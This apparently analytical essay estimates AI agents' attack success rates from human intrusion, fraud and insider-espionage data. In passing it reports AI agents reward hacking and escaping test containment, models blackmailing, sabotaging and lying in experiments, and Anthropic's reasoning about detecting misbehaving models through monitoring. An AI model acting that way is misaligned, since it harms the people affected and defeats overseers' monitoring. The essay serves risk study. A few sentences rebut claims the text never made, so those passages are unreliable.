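# Estimating how often hostile AI actions would succeed from intrusion, fraud and insider data

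## Attempts, successes and base rates

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task by taking actions such as running commands, opening websites, sending messages and moving files. Agents sometimes do things that nobody authorised. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an article published in September by the news site Axios, reported that the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, along with security researchers, were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Forecasters who study such agents want to know how many harmful acts would fail for each one that succeeds, and how many of the successes would be catastrophic.

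The first number matters because people can learn from failures. If agents typically fail nine times before they succeed, people have nine chances to notice the danger and respond, but they have none if the first serious attempt works. Decades of records of computer intrusion, fraud and betrayal by employees provide a starting point for an estimate based on human attackers. The estimate depends on how a few terms are defined, and different definitions can change it more than a thousandfold.

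### From attempt to catastrophe

An attempt is a deliberate act aimed at a harmful or unauthorised result, whether or not it works. A success is an attempt that achieves its result, and the success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1*, a standard for information security analysts, makes nearly the same distinction. A hacker who attacks a web server and fails has caused a "Threat Event" but no "Loss Event". The standard's term for the success rate, the share of Threat Events that become Loss Events, is "vulnerability". Threat Events are a wider category than attempts because they also include accidents, such as a technician tripping over a power cord.

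A plain split into success and failure hides the middle. An intruder may steal a working password and still never reach the customer database. It helps to write the path as a chain, in which the upright bar means "given that":

P(catastrophe | attempt) = P(partial success | attempt) × P(full success | partial success) × P(catastrophe | full success)

Suppose that out of 1,000 attempts, 400 get partway, 100 of those reach their goal, and one of those 100 ends in catastrophe. The three factors are then 0.4, 0.25 and 0.01. Multiplying the first two gives the success rate, 0.1, and multiplying all three gives the catastrophe rate, 0.001. The attempts include 900 failures, 99 ordinary successes and one catastrophe.

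When an estimate multiplies the success rates of successive steps, each rate has to cover only the cases that passed the step before. Intruders who pass one step are on average more skilled than those who fail, or face weaker defences, so they are more likely than a random attacker to pass the next. Multiplying averages taken over all attackers will therefore usually give an estimate that is too low.

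In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply the phases' probabilities of success for cyberattacks in which every phase must work, so each added phase lowers the overall chance of success. When an attacker needs only one of several routes to work, they multiply the chances of failure and subtract the result from one. If a fraudulent email gets an attacker in with probability 0.2 and a software flaw with probability 0.3, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.8 × 0.7), or 0.44, which is higher than the chance for either route alone.

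A model of AI agents that break out of a test has the same structure. In *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026) multiply five conditional probabilities: that the agent takes a forbidden shortcut to a better score, escapes the test environment, gains usable access to something outside, keeps that access, and goes undetected long enough to have an effect. Each simulated run is one continuous session of an agent on one task. With weak controls, 2.5% of runs ended in an incident, compared with 0.3% with strong controls at every stage. The inputs are the modellers' assumptions, so neither percentage is a measured rate, but the model shows that multiplying several moderate probabilities gives a small one.

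A chain of yes-or-no steps also leaves out partial success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) acknowledges that a step that partly works can make a later step harder or raise the victim's recovery costs, and that its own model omits both effects.

The last link, catastrophic success, needs a threshold. A catastrophic success causes harm that is far beyond ordinary losses and hard to reverse, but the exact threshold is a matter of convention. Two recent state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set it at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, as Anterola and colleagues summarise them. *Estimating Terrorism Risk*, from the American policy research organisation RAND, cites an older threshold from the insurance modellers at Risk Management Solutions, who define "macroterrorism"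 as attacks capable of causing more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or 500 injuries, or massive symbolic damage. An attack that kills 60 people and does little other damage would be catastrophic under the state laws but might not count as macroterrorism.

### Failures before the first success

Let p be the success rate. Assume for now that p is the same for every attempt and that the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next. How many attempts does a success take on average? Call the answer m. The attacker always makes one attempt. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the attacker is back at the start with m attempts still to go. So m = 1 + (1 − p)m, which gives:

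- attempts per success: 1/p
- expected failures before the first success: (1 − p)/p
- chance that the very first attempt succeeds: p

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.1, the first success takes ten attempts on average, nine of them failures, and there is a 10% chance that the first attempt succeeds without any warning. At p = 0.01, an average of 99 failures come before the first success, and the chance of no warning falls to 1%.

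The number of failures before the first success varies widely and its distribution is skewed, so it is easy to read too much into the average of nine. The chance that the first success comes on attempt number k is (1 − p)^(k−1) × p. If p is 0.1, the attacker succeeds within two attempts 19% of the time and within seven attempts 52% of the time. About 12% of the time, the attacker fails at least twenty times before succeeding.

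The assumption of a constant p matters too. If half of all agents succeed 19% of the time and the other half 1%, the average rate is still 10%, and so is the chance that a randomly chosen agent succeeds on its first attempt. But the expected number of failures before that agent's first success rises to about 52, because the weak agents fail so often. In the simulation by Ozer and colleagues, the incident rate ranged from zero among the least capable fifth of agents to 6.2% among the most capable under the weakest monitoring, so a single average can combine very different cases. The assumption that attempts are independent is just as doubtful. If every copy of one model tries the same trick, the copies may all fail or all succeed, and a rate of 10% would then mean a 10% chance that they all succeed the first time.

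Failed attempts serve as warnings only if somebody notices them. Anthropic's case that it would catch a misbehaving model rests partly on the model making repeated attempts. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post on the company's August 2026 risk report, Anthropic reasons that such a model would probably try several times, that many of the attempts would happen where they could be monitored, that staff would probably detect at least one, and that they could then limit the harm. This is another chain of conditional probabilities, and the defender needs every step to hold. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, titotal (2024) suggested that early failures by faulty AIs might alert the world, but this remains in dispute.

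### What counts as one attempt

The denominator is the number that successes are divided by. A hypothetical intruder spends a year trying to steal customer data. She runs four campaigns, each against 25 companies, for a total of 100 targets. In 250 work sessions, she takes 10,000 separate actions, such as testing a password or sending an email. By December she has data from five companies, spread across three of the campaigns.

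| One attempt is | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | Failures per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an action | 10,000 | 5 | 0.05% | 1,999 |
| a run (one session) | 250 | 5 | 2% | 49 |
| a target | 100 | 5 | 5% | 19 |
| a campaign | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.3 |
| an attacker | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0 |

Every row is correct. A company that wants to know whether it will lose its data needs the rate per target, while a police force that wants to know whether this woman will ever get anything needs the rate per campaign or per attacker. These rates are related. If each target falls with probability p, independently of the others, a campaign against n targets has at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. An attacker who fails against nearly every target can therefore still be almost certain to succeed at least once, given enough targets. For 25 targets at 5% each, the probability is 72%, close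 to what she achieved.

The numerator also depends on what counts as a success. Many of her 10,000 actions achieved their immediate aim, such as opening a mailbox with a password or getting a clerk to answer an email. If she had counted those as successes, her rate per action might be 40% or 60%.

Tests of AI agents have the same problem, because models that complete equally many steps can differ in how often they finish an attack. Anterola and colleagues tabulate results from a simulated attack on a corporate network that takes 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, both from April 2026, each completed 22 steps on average, or 69%. But Mythos Preview finished the whole attack three times as often, in six runs out of ten compared with two for GPT-5.5. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed half the steps on average and never finished.

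Ten runs are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Anterola and colleagues note that the exact 95% interval for two successes in ten runs is roughly 0.03 to 0.56, which ranges from more than thirty failures per success to fewer than one. Their table nevertheless lists the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 as below 5%, based on ten failures. Ten failures can't establish that, since an agent with a true success rate of 20% would fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time.

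### Trying, succeeding and doing damage

Analysts of terrorism have long separated three things that discussions of dangerous AI often conflate: how often an agent tries, how often an attempt succeeds, and how bad the result is. RAND defines risk as the product of threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that an attack causes damage) and consequence (the expected damage from an attack that causes any). The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, a review of more than 60 articles and reports, found the field still organised around these terms. Modellers of AI risk have adopted the same scheme. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) changes it only by splitting threat into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year.

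Forecasters have good reason to concentrate on the middle term, the success rate. RAND judged threat to be probably the greatest source of uncertainty, because it depends on the motives and plans of people who hide them, while engineers can study directly whether a given attack would get past a given defence. An AI model's motives are, if anything, harder to read than a terrorist group's. The success rate also determines the ratio of failures to successes. At a success rate of 10%, agents would fail about nine times for each success, even if they made ten times as many attempts.

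But the terms affect one another. According to the Open Group, attackers decide whether to act based on the value of what they could gain, the effort required and the risk of getting caught. People who weigh these factors skip hopeless attempts, so a success rate from human records describes attempts that someone thought worth making. An AI agent with the same skill as a human will have a lower success rate if it tries everything and a higher one if it acts only when nearly certain to succeed.

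The 2.5% from Ozer and colleagues is a rate per run, so it combines the chance that the agent takes a forbidden shortcut with the chance that the attempt succeeds. If agents took such a shortcut in a quarter of runs, the success rate per attempt would be 10%.

Severity depends on the agent's environment as well as the agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points to the importance of the systems an AI works with and the channels through which it can affect the world, such as internet access or cloud computing. For example, a forbidden command that is a nuisance on a test machine could be a disaster in the control room of a power grid.

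An agent can make an attempt without wanting to cause harm. Anthropic wrote that it did not believe Claude Mythos Preview had dangerous coherent goals, but that it had observed "a willingness to perform misaligned actions in service of completing difficult tasks". An agent that breaks into a server because the answer to its assignment is stored there has made an attempt, because the act is deliberate and the result is unauthorised. Researchers at Anthropic therefore ask why the model committed each bad act in a simulated deployment, for instance whether it failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and went ahead, and whether it made an ordinary mistake.

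An agent's motive affects which past cases are relevant to a forecast. A reckless agent has little reason to wait for a good moment and may not bother to hide, so its failures will probably be more numerous and easier to see than those of an agent with a hostile plan. Forecasters should not use the success rate of one kind of agent to estimate that of the other without justifying the comparison.

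### Which past cases to count

A base rate is how often something happened in a group of past cases, used as a first estimate for a new case. *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, an essay from the forecasting platform Metaculus, calls it one of the first things that experienced forecasters tell others to consider. The group of past cases is called the reference class. *Multitudinous outside views* notes that forecasters are advised to start from the rate of similar events, but must first judge which events are similar. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025) describe it in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* as an obstacle to estimating the probability of any single case.

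A careless choice of reference class can build the answer into the estimate. *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, a set of course notes on forecasting, describes an article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning the 2016 election. Its author had placed him in a class of candidates who are good with the media but "could never be president". The definition of the event matters as much as the choice of class. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed 1% of the world's population within a decade, a base rate of 2% per year. If the threshold is raised to 10% of the population, the rate drops to 0.2%.

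Some critics reject this method for AI disasters. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that insurers can predict a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but that AI catastrophe has no such reference class. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected candidate classes anyway, while granting that superhuman general AI is "in a real sense unprecedented". The objection is strongest against the last step, from success to catastrophe, where past cases are few and may be poor analogies. It is much weaker against the step from attempt to success, because an agent that guesses passwords or forges an invoice faces the same security controls and accounting checks as the people who tried before it, and there are records of their attempts.

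## Attacks from outside: breach reports, surveys and payment fraud

Evidence on how outsiders fare when they attack organisations comes from investigators' reports on break-ins, government surveys of the attacks businesses noticed, and banks' totals of the money thieves took and the money banks stopped them from taking. The resulting success rates range from 71% to roughly one in a million, mostly because the sources start counting attacks at different points. Few of these figures are much use for predicting how a skilled attacker would do against one chosen victim.

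### Breaches that investigators confirmed

The best-known record is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the nineteenth edition of the American telecoms company's annual study. It covers events between November 2024 and October 2025, with victims in 145 countries. Almost a hundred contributors supply data, including police forces, insurers, forensics firms that victims call in after a break-in, and companies that negotiate with extortionists. Verizon's analysts add cases that victims disclosed publicly and convert everything into a common format.

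Verizon defines an incident as a security event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and a breach as an incident with confirmed, not just possible, disclosure of data to an unauthorised party. The 2026 edition of its breach report covers 31,860 incidents and 22,624 breaches, so 71% of the incidents were breaches. That is not the share of attacks that succeed, because attempts that compromise nothing don't count as incidents.

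That conclusion is wrong, because an event becomes an incident only once something has been compromised. An intruder who tries 500 passwords and gives up has made an attempt but caused no incident. Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk expert who wrote an appendix to the report on how to use its statistics, says the data leave out attacks that failed, activity that defenders stopped before it did harm, and incidents that went undetected or didn't meet the reporting criteria. The 71% is therefore the chance that data got out, given that an attack had already done some damage and had been noticed and recorded. In the chain from attempt to catastrophe, it is closest to the middle factor, P(full success | partial success).

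The ratio of breaches to incidents is a poor estimate even of that. In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker floods a website or network with traffic until it slows down or stops working. Verizon's data include 5,514 such incidents, of which only three were breaches. The other 5,511 count as failures in the ratio, although the attackers wanted to cause an outage, not obtain data. These incidents make up 60% of all those that were not breaches. Without any change in attackers' abilities, excluding denial-of-service attacks raises the ratio from 71% to 86%.

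Other categories also distort the ratio of breaches to incidents. Employees' mistakes, such as sending a file to the wrong person, account for 1,757 incidents and 1,750 breaches, and none was an attempted attack. Among lost and stolen devices, the share of incidents that were confirmed breaches fell from 82% to 17% in a year. Verizon thinks this may be partly because victims could not confirm whether anyone had looked at the data. The entry rules also favour breaches, because an incident normally needs at least seven recorded details to qualify, but a confirmed breach can qualify with fewer. The total also depends on who collects the data, and this year's record number of breaches came partly from new contributors and from gathering cases in bulk from public extortion campaigns. One chart in the same report gives the share of incidents with confirmed disclosure as 82%, so even the simple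 ratio is uncertain.

For a criminal who wants a ransom, a breach is only a partial success, because the victim still has to pay. In Verizon's data for 2025, 31% of ransomware victims paid. The analysts got a much lower figure when they compared the victims each ransomware gang named in public with the payments that reached the gang's known cryptocurrency wallets. For the median gang, about 9% of the named victims had paid. The 31% figure may be too high, because some of Verizon's contributors handle ransom payments professionally and their clients may be more likely than most victims to pay. The 9% figure is biased downward, because gangs invent victims to look more successful, and a victim who pays quickly may never appear on the public list.

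The report does have a complete denominator for phishing tests, in which companies send their staff fake messages that try to trick them into clicking a link or giving up a password. The sender of a test knows exactly how many people received it. The median click rate was 1.4% across 8,395 email campaigns and about 2% across 35 campaigns by phone call or text message. If 100 employees receive an email and each has a 1.4% chance of clicking, independently of the others, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.986^100, or 76%, though an attacker would still have much to do to turn a click into a breach.

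Most malicious email never reaches anybody. Verizon's breakdown of email attacks draws on 3.7 billion malicious emails from the security filters that companies place in front of their inboxes. The report includes 3,814 breaches by social engineering (tricking people), or about one breach per million malicious emails. The filters and the breaches belong to different sets of organisations, so the ratio could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction, but it gives a sense of how low a success rate can be when every message counts as an attempt.

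### Attacks that businesses noticed

A survey can pick up attacks that no investigator saw. Ipsos questioned 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025 for the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), commissioned by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office. In total, 43% of the businesses and 28% of the charities reported a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. The survey's definition is far wider than Verizon's because it includes attacks that never got past the organisation's defences, such as a fraudulent email that an employee deletes.

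Among businesses that noticed an attack, 19% suffered at least one bad outcome from a list that included stolen money, damaged software, lost files and a slower website. That is about 8% of all businesses. For charities, the figures were 11% of those that noticed an attack and 3% of the total. DSIT takes the low share as a sign that a large proportion of attacks fail.

The 19% is a rate per business per year. The rate per attack must be lower, and the survey has enough detail for a rough estimate. Of the affected businesses, 29% noticed attacks at least once a week, 22% once a month, 27% less often than that and 19% only once. Suppose that these answers mean 52, 12, 4 and 1 attacks a year, where the 4 is a guess:

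0.29 × 52 + 0.22 × 12 + 0.27 × 4 + 0.19 × 1 ≈ 19 attacks per affected business

If each business with a bad outcome suffered exactly one successful attack, the success rate per noticed attack was 0.19 ÷ 19, or about 1%. The rate would be higher if some businesses suffered several, and lower if some faced attacks every hour, since "weekly or more" has no upper limit. One large company told the interviewers that it blocks over 1,000 phishing attempts a week, or over 52,000 a year. If one attempt a year got through, the success rate against that company would be about 0.002%.

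The number of recorded attempts also depends on how closely each business monitors for them. Among large businesses, 69% reported attacks, compared with 42% of the smallest, and DSIT suggests that small firms may have weaker monitoring. When a company installs a better email filter, it detects more attacks, so the measured success rate falls even if attackers steal as much as before. Undetected failed attempts inflate that rate, but unnoticed breaches are also missing from the data, which lowers it.

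Changing the numerator changes the result just as much. Of the businesses that noticed an attack, 3% had money stolen and 2% had company data altered, destroyed or taken, but 44% had been victims of a cyber crime under the legal definition, nearly always one that involved phishing. The success rate for the same businesses in the same year is therefore 2%, 19% or 44%, depending on what counts as success.

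### Payments that banks stopped

Banks have an advantage over other victims, because each fraudulent payment has an amount attached and either goes through or doesn't. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, sets the two side by side for unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal makes a payment without the account holder's permission, for example with a stolen card number. In 2025 criminals took £703.4 million this way, and the banks stopped another £1,680.9 million:

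success by value = 703.4 ÷ (703.4 + 1,680.9) = 29.5%

The banks stopped £2.39 of attempted fraud for every pound that criminals took. Criminals got 31% of the money they tried to steal through cards and 30% through online, telephone and mobile banking, but under 4% through cheques.

The success rate of cheque fraud by value fell from 31% in 2023 to 13% in 2024, which shows how unstable a rate by value can be. The value of the cheque fraud that banks stopped rose from £12.3 million to £107.4 million, while the number of successful cases fell only from 1,197 to 795. Banks could cause a change like that by stopping a few very large forged cheques, even if ordinary cheque fraud became no harder.

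A forecaster who wants to know how many failures come before a success needs a rate by case instead. The published data do not allow one. UK Finance counts a case only if somebody lost money, which gives 3,814,128 unauthorised cases, and it publishes no number of attempts that the banks stopped. It is still possible to work out how much the missing number matters. If the average stopped attempt was worth *a* pounds, the banks stopped 1,680.9 million ÷ *a* attempts, and in millions:

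success by case = 3.81 ÷ (3.81 + 1,680.9 ÷ *a*)

The average successful case was worth £184. If stopped attempts averaged the same amount, the success rate by case would be 29.5%, the same as the rate by value. If they averaged £1,000, banks stopped only 1.7 million attempts and criminals succeeded 69% of the time. If they averaged £50, banks stopped 33.6 million attempts and the success rate falls to 10%.

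Banks have more reason to hold a large payment than a small one, which favours the higher rate. But thieves may also test stolen card numbers on small purchases, many of which fail, and that favours the lower rate. The size of a prevented fraud is also partly a guess, because a thief whose first £100 purchase fails might have gone on to spend £5,000.

Between 2024 and 2025, the success rate by value fell from 33% to 29.5%, but the number of successful cases rose by 11%. Criminals are taking less money from more people. For example, the average loss in purchases made remotely with stolen card details fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025. Judged by value, the banks' defences improved in 2025, even though thieves got money from a record number of cards and accounts.

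The other main type of fraud is authorised fraud, in which a criminal tricks the account holder into sending the money. Customers lost £576.4 million to it in 248,070 cases, but UK Finance has no matching total for what the banks prevented. A partial substitute comes from bank branches, where staff who suspect a scam call the police under a scheme called the Banking Protocol. They made 12,034 calls in 2025 and prevented £58.8 million in losses, while customers sent scammers £35.8 million in 5,289 payments made at branches. If each call stopped one payment, the scammers' success rate at branches was 31% by number and 38% by value. Calls and payments match only roughly, because one victim may make several payments and some calls may concern cash or cards.

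The share of scam attempts that succeed may be falling. BioCatch, a fraud-detection company that co-wrote a foreword to the report, saw scam attempts rise by 62% in 2025 at nine British financial institutions, while UK Finance's count of successful authorised frauds rose by 7%. If both figures described the same customers, the success rate per attempt would have dropped by about a third in one year.

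### The rates side by side

| Source and what counts as success | Divided by | Success rate | Failures per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon: confirmed disclosure of data | recorded incidents | 71% | 0.4 |
| UK Finance: money taken without authorisation | pounds attempted | 29.5% | 2.4 (in pounds) |
| DSIT: any bad outcome | businesses that noticed an attack that year | 19% | 4 |
| Verizon: click on a test email | people who received it | 1.4% | 70 |
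| DSIT: any bad outcome | attacks that businesses noticed (estimate) | about 1% | about 100 |
| Verizon: social engineering breach | malicious emails (very rough) | 0.0001% | about 1 million |

A single campaign can produce success rates as far apart as these. Suppose a criminal sends a million phishing emails. Filters stop 990,000, and 10,000 reach an inbox. 140 of the recipients click, ten of those clicks give the criminal a working password, and seven of the passwords lead to stolen data. The success rate is 0.0007% per email sent, 1.4% per email delivered if a click counts as success, and 70% per compromised account. An investigator who arrives after the accounts are compromised sees only ten incidents, seven of which are breaches.

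Almost none of this criminal's 999,993 failures would alert anyone to a new danger, because filters routinely delete such emails.

### A determined attacker with one target

Mass attacks could make most of these figures useless for predicting how often a serious attacker would succeed. Suppose that 99% of attacks are careless and succeed one time in a thousand, while 1% come from determined attackers and succeed half the time. The overall success rate is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.6%. The determined attackers succeed more than 80 times as often as that and account for about five out of every six successes.

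Real attacks are mixed in this way. Half of the affected businesses in DSIT's survey had seen only phishing. An interviewee at a large travel company described amateurs who probe its network with scripts that anyone can download. A large company in the same sector nearly lost half a million pounds to a phone scam, after criminals had spent 12 months researching the person they called. The survey counts both the amateur probes and the phone scam simply as attacks that a business noticed.

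Filtering Verizon's data by attacker skill does not show how often skilled attackers succeed. The category "Basic Web Application Attacks" covers mostly simple attacks, such as logging in to a website with a stolen password, and 71% of these incidents were breaches. "System Intrusion" covers determined outsiders who combine hacking with malicious software, and 96% of these incidents (13,758 of 14,309) were breaches. Both figures are shares of incidents, so they leave out failed attacks. The sorting also depends on how the attack turned out. A login with a stolen password is a basic attack, but it becomes a system intrusion if the intruder goes on to install ransomware. Because attackers enter the "System Intrusion" category partly by getting further, it will always show a high success rate.

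Filtering the British survey by type of attack works no better. About 21% of all businesses noticed an attack other than phishing, and 3% were victims of a cyber crime that did not involve phishing. The success rate is therefore about one in seven, compared with 44% when phishing is included. If the objection were right, removing the supposedly crude attacks should raise the success rate, but it lowers it. This is partly because the remaining attacks still include many crude ones, and partly because skilled attackers trick people too. Verizon found social engineering in about a quarter of the incidents motivated by espionage.

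Attackers can also pay for other people's skill. Criminals known as access brokers break into organisations and sell the access to others. In the offers that Verizon examined, an ordinary user's account typically cost around $700 and an administrator's around $1,300. A ransomware gang that buys access starts after the stage at which most attempts fail, so its own success rate may be high only because it leaves out the brokers' failed attempts.

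Filtering properly by attacker skill would require data on skilled attackers' failures as well as their successes. Their failures are hard to identify because a blocked email or failed login reveals little about who was behind it. Groups with ties to a government were responsible for close to 15% of the breaches in Verizon's data, but nobody knows how many times they tried. In practice, filtering by skill therefore gives a share of breaches rather than a success rate.

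DSIT's 19% is the closest figure to a success rate for a determined attacker with one chosen target, because it describes what happens to one target over a year of attacks. But most of the attackers it covers were not of that kind, and it combines the efforts of everyone who attacked the business that year. Persistence should raise the rate. An attacker with a 1% chance per attempt who tried once a week for a year would have a 41% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent, and a better chance if they learned from each failure. Having a specific goal should lower the rate, since only 2% of the affected businesses had company data altered, destroyed or taken. A forecaster could reasonably start near 19% for a year-long effort and adjust in both directions, but these records do not show how large either adjustment should be.

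## Insiders: espionage, sabotage and employee fraud

Most failed attacks by outsiders end before the attacker gains access, for example when a filter deletes an email or a stolen password no longer works. Insiders, meaning people or AI agents that misuse access they were legitimately given, skip this step. Companies and governments now give AI agents this kind of access, so employees who spy, steal or sabotage may be a better reference class for them than hackers are. The records on such employees are detailed, but they cover almost only those who got caught.

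### The case for treating AI models as insiders

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) is a memorandum published in June by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. It defines insider risk by two elements: authorised access to information, networks, buildings or people, and actions that can damage national security. It argues that AI models now meet both conditions. The American military's AI platform, GenAI.mil, has over 1.3 million users, and the military also runs models on classified networks. In experiments, models have leaked information, blackmailed people, sabotaged tasks and lied about it. The memorandum therefore calls the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by human staff.

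Pistillo and colleagues concede that a model that misbehaves in an adversarial experiment won't necessarily do so at work. They give no success rates for AI models or for people, and their definition of insider risk includes accidents, which are not attempts. The six human insiders they name include Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who passed counterintelligence secrets to a foreign power, and Terry Childs, a network engineer who locked the city of San Francisco out of part of its own network. All six had taken, passed on or blocked something important before anyone stopped them, so these famous cases show what insiders can do but can't be used to estimate how often they fail.

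Access lets an insider skip the early steps between an attempt and a catastrophe, and the sensitivity of the systems determines how bad a success would be. Neither is enough to determine how often an insider who tries to do harm succeeds. An AI agent and a clerk with the same password could do the same damage but have very different success rates.

### Americans who spied

The best figures on insiders who failed come from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a research body of the US Department of Defense. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, Herbig (2017) analysed PERSEREC's database of 209 people, compiled mostly from public sources. It includes people convicted of espionage or related crimes, and others against whom there was clear evidence but who defected, died, received immunity or pleaded guilty to a lesser offence. The database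 includes failures because it counts attempted espionage.

| Began spying | People | Stopped before passing anything | Passed information | Spied for five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 6 (9%) | 62 (91%) | 25 (37%) |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 29 (39%) | 45 (61%) | 19 (26%) |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 19 (28%) | 48 (72%) | 12 (18%) |
| All | 209 | 54 (26%) | 155 (74%) | 56 (27%) |

If each person's effort to spy counts as one attempt, and passing any information counts as success, 74% of the known attempts succeeded. Herbig attributes the lower success rate in the 1980s to young enlisted men who volunteered to spy for money and usually bungled it.

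Brian Orr, a civilian computer engineer at an Air Force laboratory, failed in a typical way. He lost his access in 2011, retired, and took with him technical data on the network that controls military satellites. He sold two thumb drives of it for $5,000 to an undercover FBI agent who he thought represented China. At the other extreme, John Walker, a Navy radioman, spied for about 20 years and made more than a million dollars.

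Walker and Orr each count as one person in the database, although Walker must have handed over material many times. The rate per handover is therefore much higher than 74%. Of the 155 people who passed information, 38 lasted less than a year, 61 lasted between one and five years, and 56 lasted longer. So 117 got through the first year, and 56 of those reached the fifth. If the chance of stopping was the same in each of the four years in between, it was:

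1 − (56 ÷ 117)^(1/4) ≈ 17% a year

A spy who faced that risk and made one delivery a month would complete about 65, on average, before the career ended. The yearly risk of capture was even lower, because some spies quit by choice and investigators identified them later.

Herbig calls the apparent decline in long spying careers heartening for counterespionage, but at least part of it arises because the count stopped in 2015. Someone who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by then, and the table omits anyone who began in 1995 and was still undiscovered.

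What the 74% can't give is the share of all American spies who succeeded. Herbig has no doubt that there are more cases that nobody has uncovered or made public. Their effect depends on whether successes or failures are more likely to be missing:

true odds of success = odds in the database × (share of failures recorded ÷ share of successes recorded)

The database contains 155 successful spies and 54 who failed. If it includes every failure but only half of the successes, the true counts are 310 and 54, a success rate of 85%. If it includes every success but only a quarter of the failures, the counts are 155 and 216, a rate of 42%. The missing failures might include an analyst who copied a file and then lost her nerve, or an engineer whose letter to an embassy went unanswered. For people who got as far as approaching a buyer, 85% seems more plausible than 42%, because the authorities know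 about every spy they intercept but may never discover one who succeeds.

The 74% figure applies only loosely to an AI agent with a password, for two other reasons. Among the people who began after 1990, 44% held no current security clearance, and some had no inside access at all. Shabaan Shabaan, for example, offered Iraq a list of American spies that he had no way of getting. Passing information is also a lenient measure of success. Of the 172 people whose payments are known, 94 received nothing. About a quarter of those 94 acted out of ideology or loyalty to another country and didn't ask for money, but the others who wanted to be paid failed to get what they wanted.

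### Employees in court and employees who steal

Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Division has collected more than 3,000 insider cases since 2001, most of them from businesses and public bodies. Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) describe the collection in the seventh edition of the *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*. The researchers included only cases in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable, so that the facts would be dependable. This makes the collection good evidence on how insiders operate. Those who took data most often used email (141 incidents), removable drives (90) and paper (80). The most common form of sabotage was altering critical data, followed by deleting it.

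The same rule means the collection can't be used to estimate a success rate. An employee who tries to open the payroll database and gets an error message will hardly ever end up in court, and neither will many insiders who succeed. Gardner and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 60% of organisations had at least twenty insider incidents a year, though many of those may have been careless mistakes. The Software Engineering Institute's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) reproduces yearly surveys in which between 34% and 55% of organisations reported an insider incident. If even a small share of these incidents involved deliberate harm, 3,000 court cases in two decades are a tiny and unusual sample.

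Fraud investigators see cases that never reach court. Every two years the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, asks its members about frauds by employees, managers and owners that they have investigated. The latest edition, ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories. Victims referred 54% of them to the police or prosecutors, and 72% of those referrals led to a conviction. Only about 39% of these investigated frauds (0.54 × 0.72) would therefore have ended in a conviction.

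The median loss was $104,000, and the median fraud ran for 12 months before anyone found it. The third of cases found within six months had a median loss of $40,000, while the 5% that lasted more than five years had a median loss of $1.1 million. A quarter of all cases cost $22,000 or less and a fifth cost at least $1 million, so the average loss of $1.46 million is not typical.

The ACFE data exclude attempts that a control blocked at the outset, such as a false invoice that an accountant refused to pay. They include only thieves who were caught, nearly all of whom had taken something. The success rate is therefore close to 100% if success means taking money and zero if it means getting away with it, but both figures result from how the cases were selected. The time a thief lasts before being caught is more informative. An employee who steals once a month and lasts for the median 12 months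 has completed about a dozen thefts by the time of discovery. The data don't show how many other thieves are never discovered.

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from fellow employees. Internal audits found 15% and reviews by managers 13%. Automated transaction monitoring and surveillance each found only 2% or 3%, but the frauds they caught had run for a median of seven and six months respectively, about half as long as those exposed by a tip. Their shares may be low partly because few victims had such systems.

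### Thefts of nuclear material

Insiders look most dangerous in the records of nuclear theft. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, report that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Bunn's 2023 review, *Insider Threats to Nuclear Security*, softened this to "nearly all". In one of the first well-documented thefts, in 1992, Leonid Smirnov, a trusted longtime employee at a plant in Podolsk, Russia, took 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, the kind used in weapons. In 1998, a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried and failed to steal 18.5 kilograms, potentially enough for a bomb.

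The share of nuclear thefts that involve insiders can't be used to estimate how often insiders' attempts succeed. If there had been 20 successful thefts, all by insiders, those insiders' share of thefts would be 100% whether insiders had made 25 attempts or 2,000. In the recorded cases, though, outsiders have hardly ever managed to steal nuclear material without inside help, so access must matter a great deal.

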